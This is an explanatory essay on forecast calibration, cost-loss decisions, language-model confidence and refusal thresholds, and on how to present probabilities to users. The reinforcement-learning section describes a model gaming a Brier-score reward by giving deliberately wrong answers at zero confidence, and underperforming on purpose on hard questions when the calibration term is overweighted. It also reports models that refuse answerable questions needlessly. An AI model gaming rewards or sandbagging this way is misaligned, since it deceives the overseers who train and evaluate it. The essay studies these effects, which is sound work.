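| 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.133 |
| 0.25 | 0.130 | 0.145 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.425 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.170 |
| 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

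The sensor is better by 0.10 for ratios from 0.05 to 0.30, and the system is better by 0.075 for ratios from 0.30 to 0.80, so neither is better for everyone. The system has the better Brier score because it is better over a wider range of ratios, but that doesn't help an operator whose customers all have ratios below 0.3.

A miscalibrated predictor can also do better on the test. In an example from Feng and colleagues, it rains on half of all days. One predictor always gives 50%. The other gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right when it does. On the remaining days it gives 49% when the true chance is 51%, or 51% when the true chance is 49%. The second predictor is miscalibrated, but no user would do worse with it than with the constant 50%, and most would do much better.

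The AI system whose "30%" means 20% is also at least as good for every factory as a calibrated constant forecast. If "30%" meant 5%, factories with ratios between about 0.24 and 0.30 would be better off with the constant, because with the AI system they would pay for too many needless services.

This comparison is easier than measuring calibration decision loss because it uses only averages over all cases at each threshold, so it works even if every forecast is different. Medical researchers make the same kind of comparison at a chosen threshold when they calculate net benefit, which a later section covers.

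### Does calibration matter beyond communication?

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) argues that calibration is useful because it gives forecasters and their audience a shared meaning for "30%", but that it otherwise "doesn't mean much", since a constant forecast can be calibrated and still be useless for decisions.

Perdomo and Recht mainly study defensive forecasting, a family of methods that choose each new probability to offset past errors. These methods achieve approximate calibration in the long run for any sequence of outcomes, without any insight into what causes them. Perdomo and Recht also show that a related test is easy to pass. Suppose a forecaster must name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature stays below it on 90% of days. The forecaster can pass without any weather data by naming an impossibly high temperature on 90% of days and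 an impossibly low one on the rest.

Höltgen replies that calibration also improves decisions. If two predictors separate the cases equally well, users who trust the calibrated one do better. He adds that calibration lets users predict the results of a policy before adopting it. In his example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a utility of −1 and getting wet has a utility of −3, so it is best to carry one when the chance of rain is above 25%. With calibrated forecasts, a person can work out how often each outcome will occur at any threshold. Someone who cares only about avoiding the worst outcome can use the same forecasts and carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above zero.

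Both sides of the dispute accept that a calibrated forecast can be uninformative. The factory at 0.25 loses 0.015 a week when "30%" means 20%, although the system separates risky weeks from safe ones exactly as well as it would with the right label. If the factory knew the true frequency, it could correct the label and lose nothing, so Perdomo and Recht are right that calibration concerns the meaning of the number. But because this factory services its machine whenever the forecast is 30%, it can never learn from its own records that the true risk was 20%, and it depends on the operator to get the label right.

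## How far a language model's stated confidence can be used

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, will give a probability for almost any statement. An operator can ask for the chance that a bearing is worn, or that an answer about the bearing is right, without first collecting years of failure records. What the number means depends partly on how the operator obtains it.

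### Three ways to get a probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and for some models the operator can read these probabilities. If a multiple-choice answer is a single digit, the probability of that digit is a natural measure of confidence. For a longer answer, a common measure is the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

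Token probabilities describe how likely the model is to write particular words. If a right answer can be worded in five ways, each wording may get a low probability even when the model almost always answers correctly. The raw probabilities can also be far too extreme. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, questions with four options. To make the model's probabilities match how often it was right, they had to divide the scores it computes them from by 4.1. If the model gives one option 99% and splits the rest equally among the other three, this correction lowers the 99% to 57%.

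The operator can instead ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and use the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence. This measure, called self-consistency, shows how stable the answer is. But a model that has learned a wrong date for a battle may give it five times out of five. Five samples also limit the confidence to steps of 20 percentage points, and for long answers someone has to decide which samples mean the same thing.

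The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which works even if the developer does not release token probabilities. But the stated number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it may not match the probabilities inside the model. In the four models that Kumaran and colleagues studied, the correlation between stated confidence and corrected token probabilities was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

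No method of measuring a model's confidence is best in every case. Kumaran and colleagues found that corrected token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found the reverse for a small Llama model answering open questions about obscure facts. When they kept only the 45% of answers with the highest stated confidence, 57% were wrong, compared with 61% when they selected by token probability. The difference may come from the answer format, because an open answer, unlike a single digit, can be phrased in several ways.

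Whichever method the operator uses, the number is usually the chance that an answer is right, and the user may need a different probability. Suppose a technician asks whether a machine will fail this week and gets "no, 90% confident". If that confidence is calibrated, the chance of failure is 10%, and a factory with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 should service the machine, but a technician who reads only the "no" won't service it.

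### When to answer and when to refuse

A model that is unsure can refuse to answer, and whether it should depends on what an error would cost the user. Count a right answer as +1, a wrong answer as −L, and a needless refusal, meaning a refusal of a question that has an answer, as −R. R might be the trouble of phoning an expert. If the answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected utility of p − (1 − p) × L, and refusing has a utility of −R. Answering is at least as good when

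p − (1 − p) × L ≥ −R,

and solving for p gives

p ≥ (L − R) / (1 + L).

Suppose the company in the factory example adds a language-model assistant that answers technicians' questions about the machine. A wrong torque setting does ten times as much harm as the right one does good, so L = 10. On the day shift, an engineer is in the next room and a refusal does no harm, so R = 0 and the threshold is 10/11, or 0.91. On the night shift, nobody else is there and R = 2, which lowers the threshold to 8/11, or 0.73. If the assistant is right with probability 80%, it should answer the night shift and refuse the day shift, so it needs a different refusal setting for each.

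If R is at least as large as L, the assistant should always answer. This condition may hold for a user who only wants a rough idea of how a gearbox works and loses little from an error.

The rule changes if the question might have no answer, for instance because the technician has named a part that doesn't exist. Suppose a refusal then earns +1 and any answer costs L. If the question has an answer with probability q, the assistant should answer only when its overall chance of being right is at least

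1 − q × (1 + R) / (1 + L).

For the night shift with q = 0.8, this comes to 0.78. Since the overall chance of being right cannot exceed 0.8, the assistant would have to be about 98% sure of its answer, assuming the question has one. Even a moderate chance that the question is faulty is therefore a strong reason to refuse.

### Accuracy and usefulness on UtilityBench

In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) derived the same threshold and built a test of 15,000 questions around it. Half the questions have a known answer and come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The model should refuse to answer the other half because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information.

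Each question has its own L. Lei and colleagues showed several language models four questions at a time and asked which question's wrong answer would do the most harm if someone relied on it, and which the least. They combined these choices into a scale and set its middle value to 2. L ranges from 0.07 to about 105, with an average of 5.1, and R is 2 for every question.

The main score, UtilityAUC, also depends on how a model orders its responses. Lei and colleagues rank the responses by confidence, keep those at the top and replace the rest with refusals. They calculate the average utility for every possible cut-off, average the results, and rescale so that 0 is the worst possible score and 1 the best. They tested 20 models, including these:

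| Model | Right answers, answerable questions | Refusals, where required | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most correct answers of all 20 models but scored below the older GPT-5 because it seldom declined to answer. The published rates imply that Sol answered about 97% of the answerable questions, while Gemini 3.6 Flash answered about 77%. Sol did better than Gemini in fields where errors have minor consequences, but worse where the consequences are serious.

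The ranking depends heavily on the fact that half the questions require a refusal. Suppose every error and every needless refusal lowers utility by 2. At the rates above, Sol then has the higher average utility as long as fewer than about 31% of a user's questions are unanswerable. If every error lowers utility by 5 instead, the limit falls to about 10%. A technician who mostly asks sensible questions about a real machine might well be better off with Sol.

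The benchmark has other limits. Language models judged how bad a wrong answer to each question would be, and when 25 graduate students ranked 1,500 of the questions, their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. The models could only judge which errors are worse than others, so the middle value of 2 is an assumption, taken from research in which people weighed losses about twice as heavily as gains. The benchmark also treats a wrong answer to a given question as equally bad for everyone, so it cannot measure how well one model serves both the day shift and the night shift.

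In the main comparison, Lei and colleagues switched off thinking mode, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. When they switched it on for four models, all four gave more right answers but refused less often when they should have refused. The net effect on their scores varied, with GPT-5.6 Luna rising from 0.699 to 0.732 at its highest setting and MiMo V2.5 falling from 0.748 to 0.691.

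The main comparison also scores every answer as 1 and every refusal as 0, regardless of confidence. On a sample of 3,000 questions, replacing these scores with stated confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07 for every model tested. Using self-consistency instead made almost no difference and sometimes lowered UtilityAUC. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that was missing from their decisions to answer or refuse.

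### Do models act on their own confidence?

If a model could work out the right threshold for itself, the operator could describe in the prompt how harmful errors would be to the user and let the model decide when to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether models can do this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026). They told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a refusal earned 0, and a wrong answer carried a penalty, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. By the rule above, a model needs a confidence of only 9% to answer when the penalty is 0.1, but 99% when it is 100.

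The models kept answering nearly every question whatever the penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that they mostly got wrong. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, and telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, counting an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough for the penalty. This improved all ten models' scores on the expert questions when the penalty was 10 or more. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5 nano's from −0.69 to almost 0. But none of the ten scored above 0, which is what a system that never answers would score. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, far above its accuracy. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are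 right half the time, they pass this threshold but lose an average of 4.5 points each.

Two months later, Kumaran and colleagues published what looks like the opposite conclusion. They first recorded each model's confidence when it had to answer, then asked the same questions again with refusal as a fifth option. GPT-4o refused 57% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones it would refuse far better than question difficulty did. It was about equally likely to answer or refuse when its confidence was 77%.

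Kumaran and colleagues also changed confidence directly in Gemma 3, a Google model whose internal workings are open to inspection. They compared its internal activity on questions where it was confident and questions where it was not, then added or subtracted the difference while it answered new questions. The refusal rate ranged from 7% when they raised confidence to 66.5% when they lowered it. This is good evidence that confidence affects refusal, but they defined "confident" by the gap between the model's best answer and the refusal option, so they may also have been adjusting a tendency to refuse.

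Kumaran and colleagues show that a model refuses the questions it is least confident about. Wang and colleagues show that the cut-off for refusing stays the same when the stakes change. Both results can be true, because a model could refuse the tenth of questions it is least confident about at every penalty.

The prompts also differed. In their first prompt, Kumaran and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. In a later experiment they told the models which confidence threshold to use, so the models didn't have to derive one from a penalty. GPT-4o then refused more often as the threshold rose, but when it was told to answer above 50%, its actual cut-off was about 82%, according to the fitted model. The instruction had little effect on Gemma 3 until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and picked the one that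 worked best. They dropped a Llama model from the analysis because it refused only 4% of questions.

Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for a refusal. By the threshold rule, with R = −0.4, the model should answer only when it is more than 70% confident. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points moves the correct threshold to 99.4%, but the model still withheld about 47% of its likely errors. Raising the refusal reward to 40 points increased that share to 78%. No answer could then earn more than 1 point, so a model that maximised its points would have refused every question, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. It evidently responds to a prompt that makes refusal attractive, without calculating which choice earns the most points.

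### Better confidence by prompting or training

*I-CALM* is a prompting method that asks a model to state its confidence, announces payoffs that include a reward for refusing to answer, and lists a few principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Without this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of a set of questions about obscure facts, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. When the prompt included the payoffs and principles but didn't ask for confidence, the model answered only 25% and withheld many answers that would have been right.

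Zong and colleagues compare this with a simpler method, which collects a stated confidence for every answer and keeps the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest confidence. They report that their prompt was 28.7% better on average at withholding errors while keeping right answers. That figure is the average of a 78% gain for the small Llama model, a 16% gain for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini. For GPT-5 mini, applying a threshold outside the model worked slightly better than asking the model to decide, although the prompt reduced the model's expected calibration error from 0.17 to 0.10.

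Simply telling a model to consider the consequences is less reliable. In Lei and colleagues' tests, hinting to the models that they could refuse raised UtilityAUC in all four. Asking them to first assess each question's risk did slightly better than the hint in one model and worse in the other three.

An operator who can train a model can also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce responses that earn a high reward. If the reward depends only on correctness, a confident guess that turns out to be correct earns as much as a well-founded answer, and models tend to become overconfident. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of making the reward also depend on the stated confidence c.

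Using the Brier score as a training reward can make a model less accurate. The reward is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A model can therefore earn the highest possible reward, 0, on every question by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model with this reward, its accuracy fell to almost nothing.

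Adding 1 point for a right answer solves the problem. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is smallest when c = p, so the model gets the highest reward by stating the true probability. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the model also gains by finding the best answer. This second incentive depends on how heavily the Brier part is weighted. If it counts double, the best achievable reward is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. Failing on purpose gives a reward of 0, so the model does better by doing that on hard questions.

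The experiments support this. On the hardest group in a set of reading questions, a model trained only for correctness got 21% right, and one trained with the balanced reward got 20%. Doubling the Brier part of the reward reduced this to 10%. On a set of mathematics problems, the model trained only for correctness was clearly overconfident, while the one trained with the balanced reward was well calibrated.

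Tan and colleagues also prove that rewards of this kind are equivalent to averaging over many answer-or-refuse tests with different penalties, so training does not tie the model to one user's threshold. The evidence comes from models with roughly two to four billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models, and from questions whose answers a program can check, unlike a technician's question about a strange noise.

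### How good AI forecasters of world events have become

AI forecasters are language models that search for news and data and then state a probability for a future event, such as an election result, the outcome of a war or the release of an economic figure. Because the outcomes don't exist yet, the models can't have seen them during training. The forecasts can be checked once the outcomes are known.

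AI models improved quickly at forecasting in 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced a continuing test called FutureEval. It said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of the AI models, but projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027. By July, AI models had probably drawn level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

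These results are less conclusive than they sound. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores behind the July result come from a single exercise in 2024. The company has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is sound, because people and models answered different questions and their scores can be compared only through a statistical adjustment. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares tournament wins to exhibition matches. Claims based on questions that were already settled deserve even less trust, because information about the outcome often leaks into such tests, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses.

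A good overall score also doesn't show how often events given a 5% chance happen. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster reports that AI systems are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning and sometimes misapply probability. It would be reasonable to trust the best systems' mid-range probabilities about as much as a very good human forecaster's, and to ask for a track record before relying on very low or very high ones.

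ForecastBench, the test behind the July claim, takes some of its questions from databases and others from prediction markets (Epoch AI). For the market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August did worse than that price, and that none beat it by more than chance could explain across so many tests. Two came close to that threshold, so a small advantage may exist. But a user who can see a market price has little evidence that an AI forecast will add useful information.

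Evidence on whether AI forecasts can make money in betting is mixed. The Hindustan Times reports that the company behind the fifth-placed system in the September tournament had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio. The company could choose which questions to bet on, so it didn't need to beat the market on every question, but a few months is a short record. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) scores four models on 104 football matches and finds that good calibration and profitable bets do not always go together. A forecaster who matches the bookmaker's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated and still lose the bookmaker's margin on average.

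Many decisions depend on harder, conditional questions, such as how likely a machine is to fail if nobody services it, or how likely a recession is if the government raises a tax. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did much worse on such questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Success with ordinary forecasts therefore doesn't show that an AI's probabilities are reliable for decisions that change the outcome.

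### Applying each user's threshold outside the model

Since models estimate their confidence better than they act on it, the operator can have the model supply an answer and a probability, then use a few lines of code to compare the probability with each user's threshold. This lets a factory's day and night shifts share one assistant. If the factory hires a night engineer, it can change the night shift's threshold instead of rewording a prompt, which may not change the model's behavior as intended.

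This arrangement depends on calibration. Suppose the company checks the assistant's answers on a set of real questions and finds the following, with L = 10:

| Stated confidence | Share actually right | Utility of answering | Day shift (refusal costs 0) | Night shift (refusal costs 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 0.67 | answer | answer |
| 95% | 85% | −0.65 | refuse | answer |
| 80% | 65% | −2.85 | refuse | refuse |

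If the software used the stated numbers unchanged, the day shift would also get the 95% answers and lose 0.65 on each. The night shift would get the 80% answers and lose 0.85 more than it would by refusing. As with a miscalibrated machine forecast, the company can prevent this by relabelling 95% as 85% and 80% as 65%.

The record is easier to collect than the one for machine failures, because the company can ask the assistant hundreds of questions in an afternoon if experts have already agreed on the answers. With 300 answers at a stated 95%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, small enough to distinguish 95% from the day shift's threshold of 91%. But the questions have to resemble those that technicians really ask, including the faulty ones, because a record built only from answerable questions would make the assistant look safer than it is.

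A technician with knowledge of her own also needs the base rate, which here is the share of similar questions that the assistant gets right. If the assistant gets 95% of lubrication questions right, an answer it gives with 80% confidence should make her more doubtful.

The labels apply only to one model and one prompt. Lei and colleagues found that asking a model to state its confidence changed how informative its token probabilities were, so a small change in wording can make an old record misleading. Developers replace their models every few months, and the company would have to repeat the test each time before relying on the same thresholds.

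## Whether to give users a probability, an alarm or advice

An operator with a calibrated probability can send it to users, or use it to decide when to sound an alarm or recommend an action. Reducing the probability to a few possible messages, such as alarm or no alarm, is called coarsening. Coarsening makes the message easier to use, but the operator has to choose one probability at which to sound the alarm for users who would act at different probabilities.

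### One alarm for every factory

Suppose the company that monitors the machines sends an alarm only when the forecast is 80%. This alarm gives users the same information as the system that gave forecasts of 13.3% or 80%, because the machine fails in 13.3% of the weeks without an alarm.

The factory with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 should service its machine even in weeks without an alarm, so it still services every week and gains nothing from the alarm. The factory with a ratio of 0.25 services only after an alarm and pays 0.145 a week on average. The alarm is therefore worth 0.055 to it, compared with 0.07 for the probability.

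The company could instead sound the alarm at 30% and above. That alarm carries the same information as the vibration sensor, which was noisy in the same weeks. It gives the factories at 0.1 and 0.25 everything they need, but the factory at 0.5 gains nothing because it can't tell the 80% weeks from the 30% weeks.

| Cost-loss ratio | Value of the probability | Value of an alarm at 80% only | Value of an alarm from 30% upwards |
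|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

These values assume that each factory knows how often its machine fails after an alarm and after silence. A factory that just obeys the alarm can be worse off than with no system. If the factory at 0.1 treats silence after the 80% alarm as safe, it pays 0.13 a week instead of the 0.10 it would pay without the system. If the factory at 0.5 services its machine at every alarm from 30% upwards, it pays 0.23 instead of 0.20.

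Choosing the right alarm level requires knowing the users' risk tolerance as well as their costs. With risk aversion a = 2, the factory at 0.5 has a threshold of 27%. It should service every time an alarm set to sound from 30% upwards goes off, and that alarm is worth as much to it as the full probability.

Prior knowledge causes a similar problem. The engineer who had just rebuilt her machine put the chance of failure at 5%, and an 80% forecast raised that to 46%. An alarm that could mean either 30% or 80% has a likelihood ratio of about 3 instead of 16, so it raises her probability only to 13%. If she acts only above 25%, she would ignore every alarm, even when the forecast behind it is 80% and she should act.

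Adding alarm levels reduces the loss from replacing probabilities with alarms, because a user loses only if one message covers forecasts on both sides of that user's threshold. If all customers had thresholds of 10%, 25% or 50%, four messages with cut-offs at those values would serve everyone. But this works only while the thresholds stay the same. The engineer's rebuild changed which forecasts she should act on, and the operator did not know about it.

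### Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as valuable as another to every user, whatever their prior and utility, if and only if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing anything more about the outcome. They could do this by merging messages or adding random errors, for example.

An alarm shows only whether the probability has reached a threshold, so nobody who understands the probability can do better with the alarm. Nobody could reconstruct the 80% alarm from the 30% alarm, or the reverse, so the theorem implies that each suits some users better than the other does.

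Aitken and colleagues' Proposition 1 applies one direction of the theorem to farmers. If forecasts are calibrated, every farmer does at least as well on average with the probabilities as with a definite message computed from them, such as "true onset is not expected in the next 2 weeks". Calibration guarantees that no other rule based on the forecast does better than trusting it, and acting on the message is one such rule.

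The proposition assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. If events given a 30% probability actually happen 20% of the time, the factory with a threshold of 0.25 loses 0.015 a week by trusting the probabilities. It would lose nothing if it received only an alarm that sounds at 80%. The coarser message prevents the loss here, but correcting the 30% label would work just as well.

### The case for a simpler message

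The theorem also assumes that users read the number correctly, know their own threshold and have time to compare the two. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, reports that people often misinterpret uncertainty because they have weak numeracy and because interpreting it takes mental effort. Replacing numbers with words doesn't solve this, because audiences interpret terms such as "likely" in different ways, even though forecasters use them fairly consistently.

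Users may misjudge the probability at which they should act, even when they know all the costs. In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) asked people to decide whether to send blankets to alpacas in Peru on cold nights. Blankets cost $1,000 and an unprotected freezing night cost $5,000, so the right threshold was a 20% chance of freezing. The average participant in the first experiment sent blankets only when the chance reached about 31%. Risk aversion can't explain this, because it would have lowered the threshold. Several people thought they were being careful when they were not, including one who described a threshold of about 40% as the most conservative choice.

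A factory with a ratio of 0.2 that made the same mistake would leave its machine running at a forecast of 30%. It would pay 0.14 a week, compared with 0.11 if it obeyed an alarm that sounded at forecasts of 30% or more, so the alarm is better for this user than the probability. However, the participants had to read the chance of frost from a cumulative probability curve, and the chart may have caused some of the error.

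The National Research Council's *Uncertainty in Decision Making* (2006), written to advise the US weather service, warns that extra information can delay action when the stakes are high and time is short. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, people had less than 48 hours to decide what to do, and for most the only real question was whether to leave. The council bases this warning largely on accounts from officials and forecasters, so it is informed opinion rather than a measured effect.

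An instruction is as useful as a probability if everyone would act the same way on every forecast that triggers it. If a street has a 60% chance of deadly flooding and no resident has a threshold above 20%, "leave now" is as useful to residents as the number and quicker to understand. The officials who decide whether and where to order an evacuation still need the probability, as the council says. Some road agencies treat the roads whenever there is any chance of rain or snow, so they don't need to know how likely it is, just as the factory with a ratio of 0.02 services its machine every week regardless of the forecast.

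People's preference for definite answers is weaker evidence, because the motives behind it don't show that people decide better with less information. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) found in 16 studies of single-number predictions that laypeople cared more about a prediction being exactly right than about keeping the average error small. According to *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, some decision makers may also want a single number because it lets them blame the forecaster if things go wrong.

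### Probabilities against advice in an experiment

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested the two formats with a cost-loss game. In each of 100 rounds, students either paid a fixed cost (25 tokens for half of them, 75 for the rest) or risked losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss changed every round and averaged 50%, so without further information the best strategy was to always pay if the cost was 25 and never pay if it was 75.

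Bolton and Katok divided 240 students into eight groups of 30, four at each cost. At each cost, one group knew only that the probability averaged 50%, one saw the probability for each round, one saw advice to pay or take the risk, and one saw both. The advice followed the cost-loss rule, and students knew that following it would earn the most on average. The table shows the share of rounds in which students chose the best action.

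| Cost and best action | Average only | Probability | Advice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 75, break the habit and pay | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| Cost 25, break the habit and take the risk | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |
| Cost 75, keep the habit and take the risk | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| Cost 25, keep the habit and pay | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |

When protection was expensive and students normally went without it, far more of them paid for it in the dangerous rounds when given the probability than when given advice. When protection was cheap, however, students with the probability skipped it more often than students with advice, both when skipping was right and when it was wrong. The probability was better at getting students to depart from their habit when they should, while advice was better at keeping them to it. Giving both worked nearly as well as the better format in each case.

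The overall difference is smaller than the first two rows suggest. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as the paper's benchmark figures imply, the habit was right in three-quarters of rounds, and students made the best choice in 80% to 85% of all rounds with every format. But the mistakes may not have been equally serious. Students who saw the probability could avoid the largest risks, and the risks they took had a lower average chance of a loss than those taken by students who saw only advice.

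Bolton and Katok attribute much of the difference to the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced false alarms become less willing to heed the next one. They counted the earlier rounds in which the forecast had pointed to the wrong action in hindsight. The more such rounds students had seen, the less often they broke their habit when they should have. The effect was more than 50% stronger for students who received only advice. A student who reads "70%" and then suffers no loss can see that the forecast included a 30% chance of this, while to a student told only to "pay the cost", the advice looks wrong.

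A second study, with 118 students and a cost of 75, tested whether explaining the advice would help as much as giving the probability. The explanation was that the advice was based on comparing the cost with the average loss. It slightly weakened the cry-wolf effect but did not clearly change how often students chose the best action. Adding the probability made them much more likely to pay when paying was the better choice, but somewhat less likely to take the risk when that was better.

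In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people used a temperature forecast and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. According to the press release, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015), people are more likely to trust and follow warnings that include a probability.

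Neither experiment reproduces the pressure of an evacuation. Bolton and Katok's students earned only about $17 on average, and everyone in a group had the same costs, so the advice was right for all of them. Bolton and Katok note that advice suited to one user can be wrong for another. The case for including the probability should therefore be stronger than these results suggest when users differ as much as the factories do.

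### How to word a probability

The probability shown to users should be for the event they are deciding whether to act on. In an experiment described in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when shown the probability of winds above that speed but far more when shown the probability of winds below it, although each number implies the other. The company should therefore write "30% chance that the machine will fail this week if you don't service it" rather than "70% chance that it will keep running".

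Other wording choices mattered much less in the same series of experiments. Some psychologists recommend frequencies, such as "1 time in 10", but a later weather study found that people understood "10% chance" better. Since the evidence conflicts, an operator should test both on its own users. How well people understand a probability varies with phrasing and context, so Aitken and colleagues used focus groups of farmers to help design the monsoon messages.

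Pictures can help too. The designers of a public forecast website in the American north-west compared three symbols for the chance of rain: a question mark that darkened as rain became likelier, a bar and a pie chart. The pie chart caused the fewest misunderstandings. The site also left the space blank when the chance of an event was below 5%. That reduces clutter but coarsens the forecast, so the raisin grower with a ratio of 0.03 can't tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance.

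People think about uncertainty even when a forecast leaves it out. The same review reports that users of single-number forecasts already expect errors, often in a particular direction and without good reason, and may adjust the forecast to allow for them. For example, a user who thinks the weather service exaggerates storms may discount an accurate warning of an extreme storm. A calibrated probability at least replaces that guess with a number the operator has tested.

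### When several forecasts disagree

A user with several apps or AI systems may get several probabilities for one event. In Sarma and colleagues' second task, people saw temperature forecasts from several agencies, all described as reliable, and again decided whether to send blankets. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to the most and least worrying forecasts.

The first experiment had 156 participants and seven evenly spread forecasts. One group saw all seven curves and the other saw only the band between the outermost two. Both groups gave about three-quarters of the weight to the worst case. With forecasts from 10% to 40%, such a person would act as if the chance of frost were about 32%, although the average is 25%. Since 32% is above the threshold of 31%, they would send the blankets. Someone who used the average and the correct threshold of 20% would also send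 them, so the caution happened to compensate for the threshold being too high.

The second experiment, with 142 people, used 20 forecasts, 19 close together and one far from the rest. People mostly followed the cluster. When the outlier was the only forecast of severe cold, about 39% of participants gave it less than a fifth of the weight, and many probably ignored it.

Ignoring an outlier is sensible if the other forecasts are independent, but AI systems trained on the same records can all make the same mistake, and users can't see this from a chart. An operator with past results can estimate how much the systems overlap and combine their forecasts into one calibrated probability, as the monsoon programme did. If it has too little data for that, it can show only the outer band, so that the result doesn't depend on how many similar systems there are. However, users shown only the outer band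 tend to lean towards the worst case.

### Four ways to deliver the forecast

#### The probability alone

An operator that sends only the probability needs calibrated forecasts but does not need to know anyone's costs. It should also publish the base rate and the system's inputs. This approach works well for an experienced engineer but badly for people who have no time to think or who, like many of the alpaca participants, apply the wrong threshold. The operator can help by printing the cost-loss rule next to the probability.

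#### The probability with advice for typical users

To add advice to a probability, the operator has to know a typical user's threshold. Suppose a survey finds that the ratio of service cost to breakdown cost is typically 0.25, and the operator adds "service recommended" to forecasts of 30% and 80%. Factories with ratios near 0.25 get a clear answer, and showing the probability as well reduces the damage from false alarms. A factory with a ratio of 0.5 that follows the advice without thinking is again worse off than without the system.

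Stating the condition prevents this. "Service the machine if that costs less than 30% of what a breakdown would cost you" is correct for every risk-neutral factory that has no further information. Each manager needs to know two amounts of money, which is easier than choosing a probability, and a cautious owner can set the limit higher than 30%. Only weeks when the probability is 30% need such a condition, because in other weeks the same advice suits nearly every factory.

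#### A threshold set by each user

The system can also store a threshold for each user and send an alarm whenever the forecast exceeds it. The factories with thresholds of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 then get the full value of the probability, but on an ordinary Sunday they only have to read an alarm. The separate refusal settings for the day and night shifts work the same way. The operator also learns from the thresholds at which probabilities calibration matters most to its customers.

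The right threshold is hard to find. Asking "how likely must a failure be before you would act?" can lead owners to make the same error as the alpaca participants. It is safer to ask what a service and a breakdown cost, then divide the first by the second to get the cost-loss ratio. To gauge risk tolerance, the operator can then ask whether the owner would pay for a service if 5 in 100 machines like theirs were going to fail this week, then repeat the question with 10 and 20. If the answers put the threshold above the cost-loss ratio, and the service itself is not likely to fail, the owner has probably made a mistake and the operator should go through the costs again.

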